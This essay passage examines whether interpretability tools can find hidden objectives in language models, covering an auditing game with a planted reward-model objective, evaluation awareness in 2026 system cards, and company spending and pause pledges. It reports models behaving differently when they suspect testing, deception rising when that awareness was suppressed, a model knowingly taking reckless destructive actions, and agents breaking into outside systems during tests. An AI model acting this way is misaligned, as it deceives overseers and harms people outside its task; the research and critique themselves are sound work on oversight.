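### The 2025 auditing game

The exercise that encouraged Amodei in 2025 was an auditing game. Four teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a language model (Samuel Marks et al., *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025).

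The researchers planted the objective using reward models. A reward model is a second network that scores a chatbot's answers during training, in place of human raters, and it has quirks that a chatbot can learn to exploit. Marks's group invented 52 quirks, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish. They trained the chatbot on made-up documents that described the quirks as real, then trained it to exploit most of them. It also exploited the quirks they had left out of this second stage. The chatbot had therefore learned a general aim, to do whatever reward models score highly, and a team that noticed only the chocolate would have missed it.

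Three of the teams could inspect the model's weights and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and did not find it.

This was a success for auditing, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the losing team lacked the training data as well as the weights. A fair test of interpretability would have needed a team with the data but not the weights. The winners used SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing answers, and searches of the data. In a follow-up study of eight techniques, the researchers found that semantic search, which looks for text by its meaning and doesn't examine the model's internals, did well as an alternative to SAEs.

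The game put interpretability at a disadvantage in one respect, because the training data contained documents that nearly stated the flaw, which made searching the data unusually productive. If a model picks up a bad aim by accident, there may be no such documents to find.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Casper had complained in 2024 that Anthropic hadn't compared SAEs with other methods. Several groups have since done so, and the simplest rival is a linear probe. A researcher collects examples of a model's internal activity x, labels each one (harmful request or harmless request, say), and finds the weights w that best separate the two groups:

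score(x) = w·x + c

A score above zero means "harmful". An SAE probe does the same with the strengths of a few features in place of the raw activity:

score(x) = v₁·f₁(x) + … + v_k·f_k(x) + c

If the features found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) match real concepts, a classifier trained on those features should learn from fewer examples and make fewer silly mistakes. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using 113 sets of yes-or-no questions about text. They chose conditions that should have favored SAEs: few examples, lopsided classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. SAEs sometimes did better on individual datasets. But when the researchers picked the best of several methods for each case, including SAEs among the options didn't consistently improve the results.

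They also thought at first that SAEs were good at exposing badly made datasets and misleading correlations, but then found that simple methods could do that too. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they say promising results repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline. They add that "we really wanted SAEs to win", which makes the negative result more believable. Kantamneni was later an author on Anthropic interpretability papers, so he evidently didn't think the whole field was hopeless.

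Google DeepMind's team came to a similar view in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested ways to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that the detector hadn't seen in training. Linear probes did this very well and used little compute, while SAE probes did worse. The team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment".

Two studies from 2026 suggest why SAE features have been less useful than hoped. One of them, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial data into which the researchers had put known features. Three of the four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although their reconstructions explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the data. Anthropic had reported that its SAEs explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activity.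 Real activity differs from artificial data, so the 7 to 9 per cent figure cannot be applied to Claude, but a good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses.

The other study, by Ronge and colleagues (January 2026), repeated Anthropic's demonstrations with publicly available SAEs for Llama 3.1. Like Anthropic, they could extract features and steer the model with them. But the results depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the surrounding text, and they had trouble distinguishing features on similar themes. A developer using such a feature as a safety control would have to choose the right layer and strength for text nobody had tested.

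The best defence of SAEs is that they need no labelled examples, so they can find things nobody suspected, whereas a linear probe needs labels and can find only what somebody already suspects. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI made good use of this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which studied a model that had turned broadly malicious after training on a narrow set of bad examples. By comparing features before and after that training, they found a "toxic persona" feature associated with morally dubious characters, without having to guess in advance that it existed. Turning it up or down made the bad behaviour stronger or weaker. SAEs look more useful for suggesting what to look for than for reliably detecting it, and Amodei's "MRI" would have to do both.

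### Why some researchers expect it to fail

Dan Hendrycks, who helped develop the statistical test for safety-washing, thinks the problem is more fundamental than SAEs. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) trace the failure to "a flawed foundational assumption" that people can understand a large model by taking it apart into small mechanisms. They compare AI models to other complex systems, such as brains and the weather, whose behaviour doesn't reduce to a few simple parts. They argue that if a task needs billions of numbers, there may be no short, accurate description of how a model does it.

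Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite a case in which DeepMind researchers spent months working out how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice test. The explanation held up only partly when the researchers changed the format of the test. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather work from the top down, looking for patterns across the whole network that correspond to something like honesty, than study small mechanisms.

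The newsletter version of the essay wrongly says that DeepMind was deprioritising mechanistic interpretability. The team had announced that it was deprioritising sparse autoencoders, as the version on the AI Frontiers website says.

Neel Nanda, who runs that team, is pessimistic for a different reason. In a personal post from May 2025, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he doubts that current research will produce highly reliable ways of checking a superintelligent system, "with interpretability or otherwise". He finds it exceptionally hard to reason about how a system much smarter than himself might get around a safeguard. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Wiblin says Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

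Nanda still wants the research to continue, because he thinks a tool can be unreliable and worth having. Suppose behavioural tests miss a deceptive model one time in five, and an internal tool misses it half the time. If the misses are independent, both fail together only one time in ten:

0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

The improvement depends on the tool and the testers failing independently. If the tool misses the same models that the testers miss, the combined failure rate could stay at one in five. Nanda calls interpretability a source of "de-correlated signal", but tests on ordinary models can't settle whether the signal is de-correlated for a model that is trying to avoid detection.

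Hendrycks and Hiscott imply that Amodei backed the wrong method, while Nanda implies that he promised more than any method can deliver. Nanda's criticism is more damaging to the 2025 essay, because Amodei's case for the scan was that it could give assurance that behavioural tests cannot.

### The turn to practical work

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Nanda and colleagues, describes a move to "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers choose a concrete safety problem and measure whether they are solving it. The team no longer assumes that a more complete explanation of a network is progress in itself.

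Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, took his main example from Anthropic. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic's researchers wanted to know how Claude Sonnet would act if it didn't recognise one, and the method that worked best was activation steering, which is very simple. A researcher averages the model's activity on prompts that look like tests, subtracts its average activity on prompts that look real, and calls the difference v. While the model runs on a new prompt, the researcher removes some of v from its activity:

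x_new = x − α·v

The number α sets how much to remove. The method needs no dictionary of 30 million features, and Nanda reports that it did better than more complex ones.

Anthropic's own team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had historically aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models", but that over the past year its priorities had "shifted substantially" towards work that could help safety at once or within 6 to 18 months. The team now focuses on catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, though it still does some basic science.

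Lindsey's main reason is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If developers can learn less from what models write, they need interpretability more, so events have supported Amodei's warning on this point.

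He bet that the field would have a reliable scan within five to ten years if it stayed on its 2025 trajectory, but the two best-known teams have both left that trajectory. The practical work may produce something useful sooner, but it isn't obvious that tools for known problems will ever become a scan that a developer can trust to find unknown ones.

### Newer ways of reading a model

Anthropic's two most interesting methods of 2026 both try to read a model's activity at the level of thoughts. This is closer to the top-down approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer than to the circuit research of 2025.

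One is the natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives the activity x and writes a description of it in English. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activity, giving x̂. The researchers train both copies together to make the difference small:

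‖x − x̂‖²

A description that leaves out something important should lead to a bad reconstruction, so training should make the descriptions more informative, and by the researchers' measures it did. But the formula doesn't reward sentences for being true. A description can contain a false detail that doesn't hurt the reconstruction, or carry information in its phrasing that a human reader misses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't directly encourage faithful explanations, and they checked their case studies with other methods.

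Anthropic also ran a new version of the auditing game in which AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with the new tool did better than those with the baseline methods. They could succeed even without the model's training data, which answers the most obvious objection to the 2025 result. However, researchers had still planted the flaw, and Anthropic evaluated its own work.

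Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, even if it doesn't. They report that these concepts make up a small, privileged part of the model's activity, which it can describe, deliberately change and use in step-by-step reasoning. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the human mind in which a few items at a time become available to reasoning and speech while most processing goes unnoticed. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

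This suggests where an auditor could look. If a model has to hold a plan in this workspace to reason about it, a secret plan should leave a trace there. Gurnee and colleagues say that the method uncovers reasoning and reactions that don't appear in the output, and they apply it to alignment audits. But they describe the workspace as sitting on top of much more automatic processing. A harmful habit that needs no deliberation might never pass through the workspace.

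### What the 2026 system cards report

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and risks. Anthropic has used internal analysis in several of its 2026 cards, mainly to ask whether a model recognises safety tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness:

| 2026 | Model | What internal analysis found | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
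| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Some unspoken belief that it was in a test | Released it |
| April | Mythos Preview | Signs of such a belief in about 29% of transcripts | Limited it to selected partners because of its hacking ability |
| June | Mythos 5 | Awareness that some of its reckless actions were transgressive | Released it, with a more restricted version for the public |
| July | Opus 5 | Test awareness affected a choice in 32% of transcripts | Released it |
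| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | The same in 35% | Released it in the same two forms |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | The same in 36% | Released it |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | The same in 43% | Released it in the same two forms |

The 29 per cent for Mythos Preview comes from an earlier method, so it doesn't belong to the same series as the last four figures.

Anthropic devoted a long part of the Mythos Preview card to the model's awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the card, breaks the results down by turn (one step by the model in a conversation). The model showed awareness of a test only in its internal activity in 6.5 per cent of turns, only in its words in 0.8 per cent, and in both in 0.3 per cent. A further 9.4 per cent were unclear, and the rest showed no awareness.

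A reader of the outputs alone would therefore have caught 1.1 of the 7.6 per cent, or about one case in seven. This is the best published evidence that looking inside adds something. The same numbers also show how much the internal method misses. In the 1.1 per cent of turns where the model said it suspected a test, the method agreed only 0.3 times in 1.1, or 27 per cent of the time. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches, and the same sum here gives

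6.8 × 1.1 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 25 per cent of turns

This is a rough guess, since it treats the two methods as independent, which they probably aren't, and the 0.3 is rounded. But it suggests the true rate could be well above what either method found.

Test awareness matters if it changes behaviour, as it did in Mythos Preview. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signs of this awareness, deceptive behaviour increased by more than it had in recent earlier models. Suppression can also disturb other things in a model, so the increase may not be due only to reduced awareness. Still, researchers could not have discovered this safety finding by reading the model's answers.

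According to Anthropic's card, Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and interpretability indicated that it was aware at the time that these were transgressive. The internal analysis added to what the outputs showed by helping to distinguish a blunder from something closer to knowing misconduct, and the two call for different retraining. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* makes a similar point about Mythos Preview, an earlier model in which Anthropic's tools detected features related to concealment and strategic manipulation.

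By November the evidence had become harder to interpret. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains how Anthropic got the 43 per cent figure for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. The figure therefore leaves out transcripts in which the model recognised a test but did not change its behaviour.

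cheema complains that the card says almost nothing about how awareness changed the model's choices, or by how much. This is a good objection. If a model refuses a dangerous request because it recognises a test, the test makes it look safer than it is. If it attacks a target because it believes the target is fake, the test makes it look more dangerous. The 43 per cent could contain any mixture of the two.

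### Whether a finding has stopped a release

None of the restrictions in the table came from a discovery inside a model. Mowshowitz, in thezvi's *Claude Mythos*, explains that Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because it could have given attackers a way into almost all important software, which people could see from what the model did. The most serious change in Anthropic's view of misalignment also came from model behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

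In those incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic looked for more cases by searching text. It first searched its records for signs such as public internet addresses, then had Claude read the 9.2 million transcripts this flagged. The interpretability team did useful work helping to investigate what the models had been thinking, but this came after the harm.

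Interpretability has a formal place in Anthropic's argument for release. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls it "very unlikely" that the company's models have a severe and pervasive misalignment nobody knows about. The report gives four grounds: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way Anthropic trained these models, and the alignment assessment, which includes interpretability. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

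Mowshowitz's account of the next update, in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, suggests how much that last ground matters. Anthropic accepted that the stronger abilities of Mythos 5.2 weakened it, but said that other evidence would still support its conclusions. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk is low. But if the conclusion stands without much help from the alignment assessment, only a very alarming interpretability result would overturn it. He asks what results on Anthropic's biology and cyber tests would have changed the company's mind. The same question applies to evaluation awareness, which rose from 32 to 43 per cent in four months while the releases continued.

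Internal monitoring has affected releases in a milder way at Google DeepMind. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), by János Kramár and colleagues, describes probes that read a model's internal activity to detect misuse. Probes trained on short prompts had difficulty with very long ones, so the team redesigned them, and Google now uses such probes in public versions of Gemini. However, probing is the low-compute method that had outperformed SAEs a year earlier, and these probes detect misuse by users, whereas Amodei's scan would look for problems in the model itself.

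OpenAI has published less evidence that interpretability affects its releases. Its toxic persona study could help the company notice a model becoming misaligned during training, and its measurements of Astra's chain of thought show outsiders that one form of oversight is getting weaker, but neither is a decision about a release.

None of the evidence here shows a company blocking a release because of an interpretability finding, but that doesn't mean it has never happened. A developer could find a serious problem in an early version, retrain the model, and mention it briefly or not at all. But Anthropic has a strong incentive to publicise such a case, since it would be the best possible answer to the charge of safety-washing. The findings in the company's system cards are too substantial for the research to be just for show, but they give much less support to the idea that it delays or stops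 releases.

### The 2027 goal

Anthropic aims to reliably detect most model problems "by 2027." That could mean by the start of 2027, four weeks after Lindsey's update, or by the end of that year.

On the public evidence, Anthropic had not met the goal by December 2026. Its tools had found planted objectives, unspoken awareness of being tested, and knowing misconduct, which is considerably more than they could do in April 2025. But Anthropic would have to know how many problems the tools miss before it could claim that they detect most of them, and the Mythos Preview figures suggest that they miss a good deal. Lindsey writes of the urgency of "improving, evaluating, and deploying" ways to monitor a model's internal activity, which suggests that Anthropic was still evaluating its methods and did not yet have a reliable detector.

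Hidden misbehaviour is hard to detect reliably when it is rare. Suppose 100 out of a million transcripts contain it. Even a tool that catches 90 per cent of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the good ones would raise 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Somebody would have to check them all, probably with another AI model. These numbers are invented, but a company that reviews millions of transcripts faces the same kind of problem.

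Both versions of Anthropic's newest model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. To compensate, the company relies on monitoring during training, transcript reviews, outside testing and interpretability. Interpretability is one of four sources of evidence, much as Nanda recommended in 2025, and far from the independent scan that Amodei had in mind.

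## Whether spending and restraint match the stated urgency

A company that thinks it is running out of time should be willing to give something up to get more of it. Economists call an act a costly signal if it requires a sacrifice that someone insincere would be unlikely to make. A ten-year guarantee on a car is an example, because a manufacturer that knew its cars broke down after three years would lose money on it.

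Suppose an act costs a company C. Doing it publicly brings a benefit B, such as recruits, customers or friendlier politicians. The company also values the added safety for its own sake at V. If it uses safety only for show, V is zero, and it will act only when B is greater than C. A sincere company will act when B + V is greater than C. So the act separates the two kinds of company only when

B < C < B + V

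A large sacrifice can prove very little about a company's concern for safety. If withholding a model costs $1 billion in sales but earns $1.5 billion worth of goodwill, a company that cared nothing about safety would still have reason to withhold it. How much a company will give up also depends on the danger. It might give up a fortune to keep its models away from terrorists and hardly anything to find out how they work. A company can also be sincere and still do much less than its own warnings call for.

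### What interpretability gets

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to publish what they spend on interpretability, how much computing power the research uses, or a current count of the people who do it, so outsiders have to guess. One person online estimated the number of technical safety staff from the companies' research agendas and publications. When a reader expressed surprise at how low the numbers were for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the estimator agreed that they might be too low.

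Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. She said investment in safety roles looked like "a rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems. Her comparisons were rough and covered AI safety in general, not just interpretability. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by the end of September 2026, according to thezvi. That autumn it moved 100 or more people, about 2 per cent of its staff, to alignment, security and related projects, but nobody has said how many of them went to interpretability.

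Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that sales and related roles grew within a year from 17 to 31 per cent of job openings at Anthropic, and from 18 to 28 per cent at OpenAI. Both companies were growing fast, so this doesn't mean that either hired fewer safety researchers.

For computing power there is one useful number, the 6 per cent of Anthropic's research computing that went to safety in a sample week in July 2026. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. If the week was typical, safety research used at most

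0.06 × $8.95 billion ≈ $540 million

in six months. The true figure must be lower, because the $8.95 billion also pays for running Claude for customers, and interpretability gets only part of what is left. But a small share of Anthropic's budget is a lot of money by academic standards. If interpretability got a tenth of that $540 million, it would still have six times the grant that pays for the National Deep Inference Fabric.

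It is hard to say what share would be enough. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers asked companies to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety, more than five times Anthropic's figure for the week. But a lack of good ideas or experienced people may limit interpretability more than computing does, in which case a company could triple the team's computing budget and learn little more.

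Google DeepMind has given a rare account of how much computing one interpretability project used. To make the first Gemma Scope collection, its team used over 20 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-3, or about 6 × 10²² operations. That is only about 0.6 per cent of the 10²⁵-operation threshold in Anthropic's proposed framework for regulation.

Published papers are a rougher guide. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney and colleagues counted 80 papers on safe AI development that the three companies had published between January 2022 and July 2024, fewer than one a month for each company. Interpretability was not among the three kinds of research they expected companies to keep neglecting. Their count gives a short note the same weight as a project with 34 million features, and it leaves out unpublished work.

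For the latest *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, seven experts gave Anthropic a C+ overall and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. No company got more than a D+ in the category that includes technical safety research. These grades don't measure spending either. The panel told Anthropic to take prevention "as seriously as interpretability/detection", since finding a fault doesn't remove it, but didn't complain that the company neglects interpretability. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long wanted aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several panelists share its concerns.

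### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured up to then. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and its plan included automated interpretability.

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, not of what it would have later. If the company's capacity doubled every year, the same amount would be only 2.5 per cent of the total by July 2026. OpenAI also said the team would get the computing power "over the next four years", which could mean a fifth of the 2023 machines throughout or a fixed amount of computing spread over the period.

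Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and that it never came close to receiving the promised 20 per cent of computing power. Sutskever and Leike both resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other groups. Leike, who later joined Anthropic, wrote that his researchers had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

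OpenAI kept doing interpretability research. It published its sparse autoencoders for GPT-4 a few weeks later and the toxic persona study in 2025. But the promise is a good example of a signal that required no immediate sacrifice. It brought OpenAI headlines and recruits in 2023, while the company would have had to provide the processors over the following years. Anthropic doesn't appear to have promised its interpretability team a share of its resources, so nobody can accuse it of breaking such a promise.

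### The promise to stop

Anthropic did make a potentially much more expensive promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023: it would pause the training of more powerful models if it couldn't meet the safety standards it had set for them. The announcement added that the standards for the most dangerous models might require research nobody had yet done, such as using interpretability to show that a model was unlikely to do something catastrophic. If Anthropic had made that a firm requirement, it would have had to wait for interpretability before scaling further. Of the company's commitments, the promise to pause came closest to matching the argument of Amodei's essay.

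Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Since Amodei thinks American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, the policy will seldom require the company to pause.

Nathan Calvin included the change in a list of nine complaints about Anthropic's conduct that he published in October 2026. In his reply, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, which fits his belief that one company's pause achieves little while others carry on. But Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, when it made the promise, so he could have made the same argument then. The timing weakens his defense too, because Anthropic gave up the promise in February 2026, the month it first had models of its powerful Mythos class and the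 promise started to look hard to keep. That may be a coincidence, but a promise to stop is only useful if the company keeps it when stopping is against its interests.

According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Senator Bernie Sanders collected several of the old pledges in a letter to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. He quoted OpenAI's 2025 statement that it would "halt further development" if capabilities became critical before it had strong safeguards. He told the three men that this moment had come and asked them to "stand by your words".

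### What Anthropic has committed itself to buy

The first four items on Calvin's list, as thezvi sets them out, concern growth: a team designing Anthropic's own chips, deals for $500 billion in computing power, Claude's lead role in 26 per cent of AI development tasks, and huge internal spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and came before his September 2026 call for pacing. That is a fair defence against the charge that he broke his word on pacing, but it doesn't reconcile the growth with his 2025 essay, in which he had already warned that models were advancing faster than the tools for understanding them.

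The $500 billion figure was too low. Anthropic filed its prospectus, an S-1, on 26 October and amended it a week later. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts the company's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, with another $150 billion to $175 billion in arrangements without fixed amounts. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) gives $895.4 billion for contractual obligations. Some of the agreements are conditional, so Anthropic may pay less.

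About half of the $900.9 billion is due by the end of 2030. That averages more than $100 billion a year, about three times Anthropic's revenue of $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, reported that Anthropic can't cancel most of its cloud deals and must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined $252 billion "regardless of actual usage".

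Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, but each of these contracts makes stopping more expensive. A defender can reply that Anthropic could use the computers to serve existing models or do safety research while it paused training. It could do so for a time, but it has told investors that new models drive its revenue, and it has to roughly triple that revenue to pay the bills.

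Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus for thezvi, concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement. The company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Faster AI research could also help interpretability, since Claude can label features and run experiments. But in the sample week, Anthropic gave about 16 times as much research computing to other work as to safety.

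One of Calvin's smaller complaints concerns a letter Anthropic sent to Congress after Claude broke into outside organisations' systems during misconfigured tests. Anthropic wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", a claim it later walked back. Since Anthropic says nobody can tell a model's goals from its behaviour, it should have hesitated to tell legislators that its own model's goals were fine. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter better.

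### Amodei's list of sacrifices

Amodei also replied with a list of his own. He claimed that over the same year Anthropic had done things for safety that were commercially costly, and that these "far outweigh" what Calvin had listed. Apart from its work on legislation, the main items were:

| What Anthropic did | What it cost | Another reason to do it | Connection with interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
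| Kept Mythos-class models from general release, February to June 2026 | Sales, and part of a lead of several months | Blame and legal trouble if criminals had used them | None |
| Filtered biological questions strictly | Customers in biomedical research | One attack with Claude's help could ruin the company | None |
| Refused to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | Short-term business | Favour in Washington, and less copying by competitors | None |
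| Refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude | A contract and a long legal fight | Standing with staff and some customers | None |
| Supported export controls on chips | Trouble with important partners | Chinese competitors get fewer chips | Indirect, if the lead buys time for research |
| Published long model cards and risk reports | Staff time and some bad publicity | Customers and regulators want them | Direct, since the cards report what the tools find |
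| Gave nearly 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund | About $70 billion at the November share price | Reputation | None stated |

The dispute with the Pentagon is the most convincing example of restraint. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026) reports, citing the prospectus, that the administration moved to restrict Anthropic's government business after the company opposed mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic largely won in court in August, but in September an appeals court upheld a separate decision to label it a supply-chain risk. A company interested only in appearances would probably have settled with its most powerful opponent. However, Anthropic didn't refuse all military work, and the Future of Life Institute's panel criticised it for "questionable military engagements".

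The biological filters are also good evidence, since Anthropic loses business over them every day. A company has a selfish reason to prevent a bioweapon attack with its product, but those rivals have the same reason and, by Amodei's account, have chosen looser filters. He adds that Anthropic spent months trying to stop the filters from blocking legitimate work and that biologists still joke about them.

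The Mythos delay is harder to judge. Amodei writes that releasing the models to everyone would have been "much more economically rational", and that waiting gave many companies time to secure their systems. He doesn't put a figure on the lost sales. The sacrifice was real, but an early release might have gone badly for Anthropic anyway. Even Claude Fable 5, the safeguarded successor it released in June, was among the models that export controls soon took offline. The delay also applied only to customers. Anthropic could still use its models to build the next ones, so the delay slowed sales more than AI development.

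Outsiders can learn the least from Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese-controlled companies. No rival seems to have copied the policy, which suggests that it costs money, but it also suits a company that wants Washington to see it as an ally against China. Amodei adds that Anthropic is cracking down on distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers. Mint reports that Anthropic estimates 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and says these customers probably include other AI developers. On revenue of $33 billion in nine months, that share comes to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Anthropic would give up a lot of money by cutting all these customers off, though most companies would pay something to stop competitors from copying their product.

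Mowshowitz agrees that the acts on the list came at substantial cost, and he doesn't think any of them was a scheme. But he believes that in several cases Anthropic had to act as it did for other legitimate reasons, including some the public can't see.

Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic will lose money over some dangers. Nearly all of those dangers come from people who might misuse a model, such as hackers, terrorists and governments. The 2025 essay gave most weight to a different danger, that a model could have hidden aims of its own. Apart from the reports, nothing on the list shows Anthropic paying to reduce that danger. Calvin's list is mostly about how fast the company is building. So even if Amodei is right that his items outweigh Calvin's as sacrifices, Anthropic could still be adding to the problem the essay described.

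### Pauses in training

Anthropic did hold back some training in 2026, which is more relevant to the essay than a delayed release. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it disclosed that it had taken two steps after the discovery of Claude's break-ins. It had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, and it had paused for several weeks its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that a model learns from by trial and error. In the autumn, it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which The Indian Express says was over security concerns.

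After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI similarly slowed its most advanced training to put stronger security in place, Axios reported.

These pauses showed some restraint, since staff moved to safety projects and each week of delay gave rivals a chance to catch up. But the companies also had urgent practical reasons to pause, because another break-in could have led to lawsuits or new laws. The pauses also gained little time. In Amodei's 2025 forecasts, the shortest gap between powerful AI and a reliable scan was about 2.3 years, or 120 weeks, and a six-week delay covers 5 per cent of that.

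In thezvi's reading, the prospectus commits Anthropic to embedded evaluators but makes the rest of its pacing conditional on the whole industry taking part. The Future of Life Institute found the same condition in earlier statements by Anthropic and OpenAI. Both had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that others could verify, and no company offered to go first.

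### The share sale and Senator Warren's letter

In October 2026 Anthropic was preparing to go public. Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns AI Giant Could Leave 'Americans Holding* quotes from a letter that Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, sent to Amodei on 27 October. She reminded him that he had said "we still only understand a tiny fraction of what goes on inside these models", and that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". She argued that a massive inflow of public money was likely to "catapult" the technology forward while people were still debating those risks.

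Most of the letter was about savers. Infobae's *Warren advierte que la salida a bolsa de Anthropic obligará a fondos* (2026) explains that index providers had dropped the waiting periods for new companies, so retirement funds would have to buy Anthropic's shares soon after the listing, whatever the price. Warren asked ten questions and wanted answers by 3 November. On the eve of the listing, she complained that Anthropic "fails to answer for the potential threats to Americans' retirements", according to Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat*.

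The warnings in the prospectus are weak evidence that Anthropic is sincere. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, who notes that companies going public commonly disclose a long list of risks. Investors can sue a company that leaves one out, so Anthropic had a financial reason to include them. Even so, Anthropic admitted to investors that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, which closely matches Amodei's essay.

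Warren's argument about money is stronger. Anthropic already had far more cash than any interpretability programme could use before the share sale raised another $81.3 billion. It needs sums like these for computing power. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic wanted investors to pay for "a race to more autonomous AI" even though it admits that its models may improve faster than its means of keeping them safe.

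Some people read Amodei's September call for pacing as marketing for Anthropic's share sale. Alberto mentions this reading but thinks Amodei is mostly honest, partly because he called for safety regulation long before he had much power. If investors had expected a serious slowdown, the call could have been very costly for Anthropic, and so a sign that Amodei meant it. But it doesn't seem to have cost much, since the sale valued the company at more than $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May. Investors may have thought that pacing would never happen, or that it would protect the companies already ahead.

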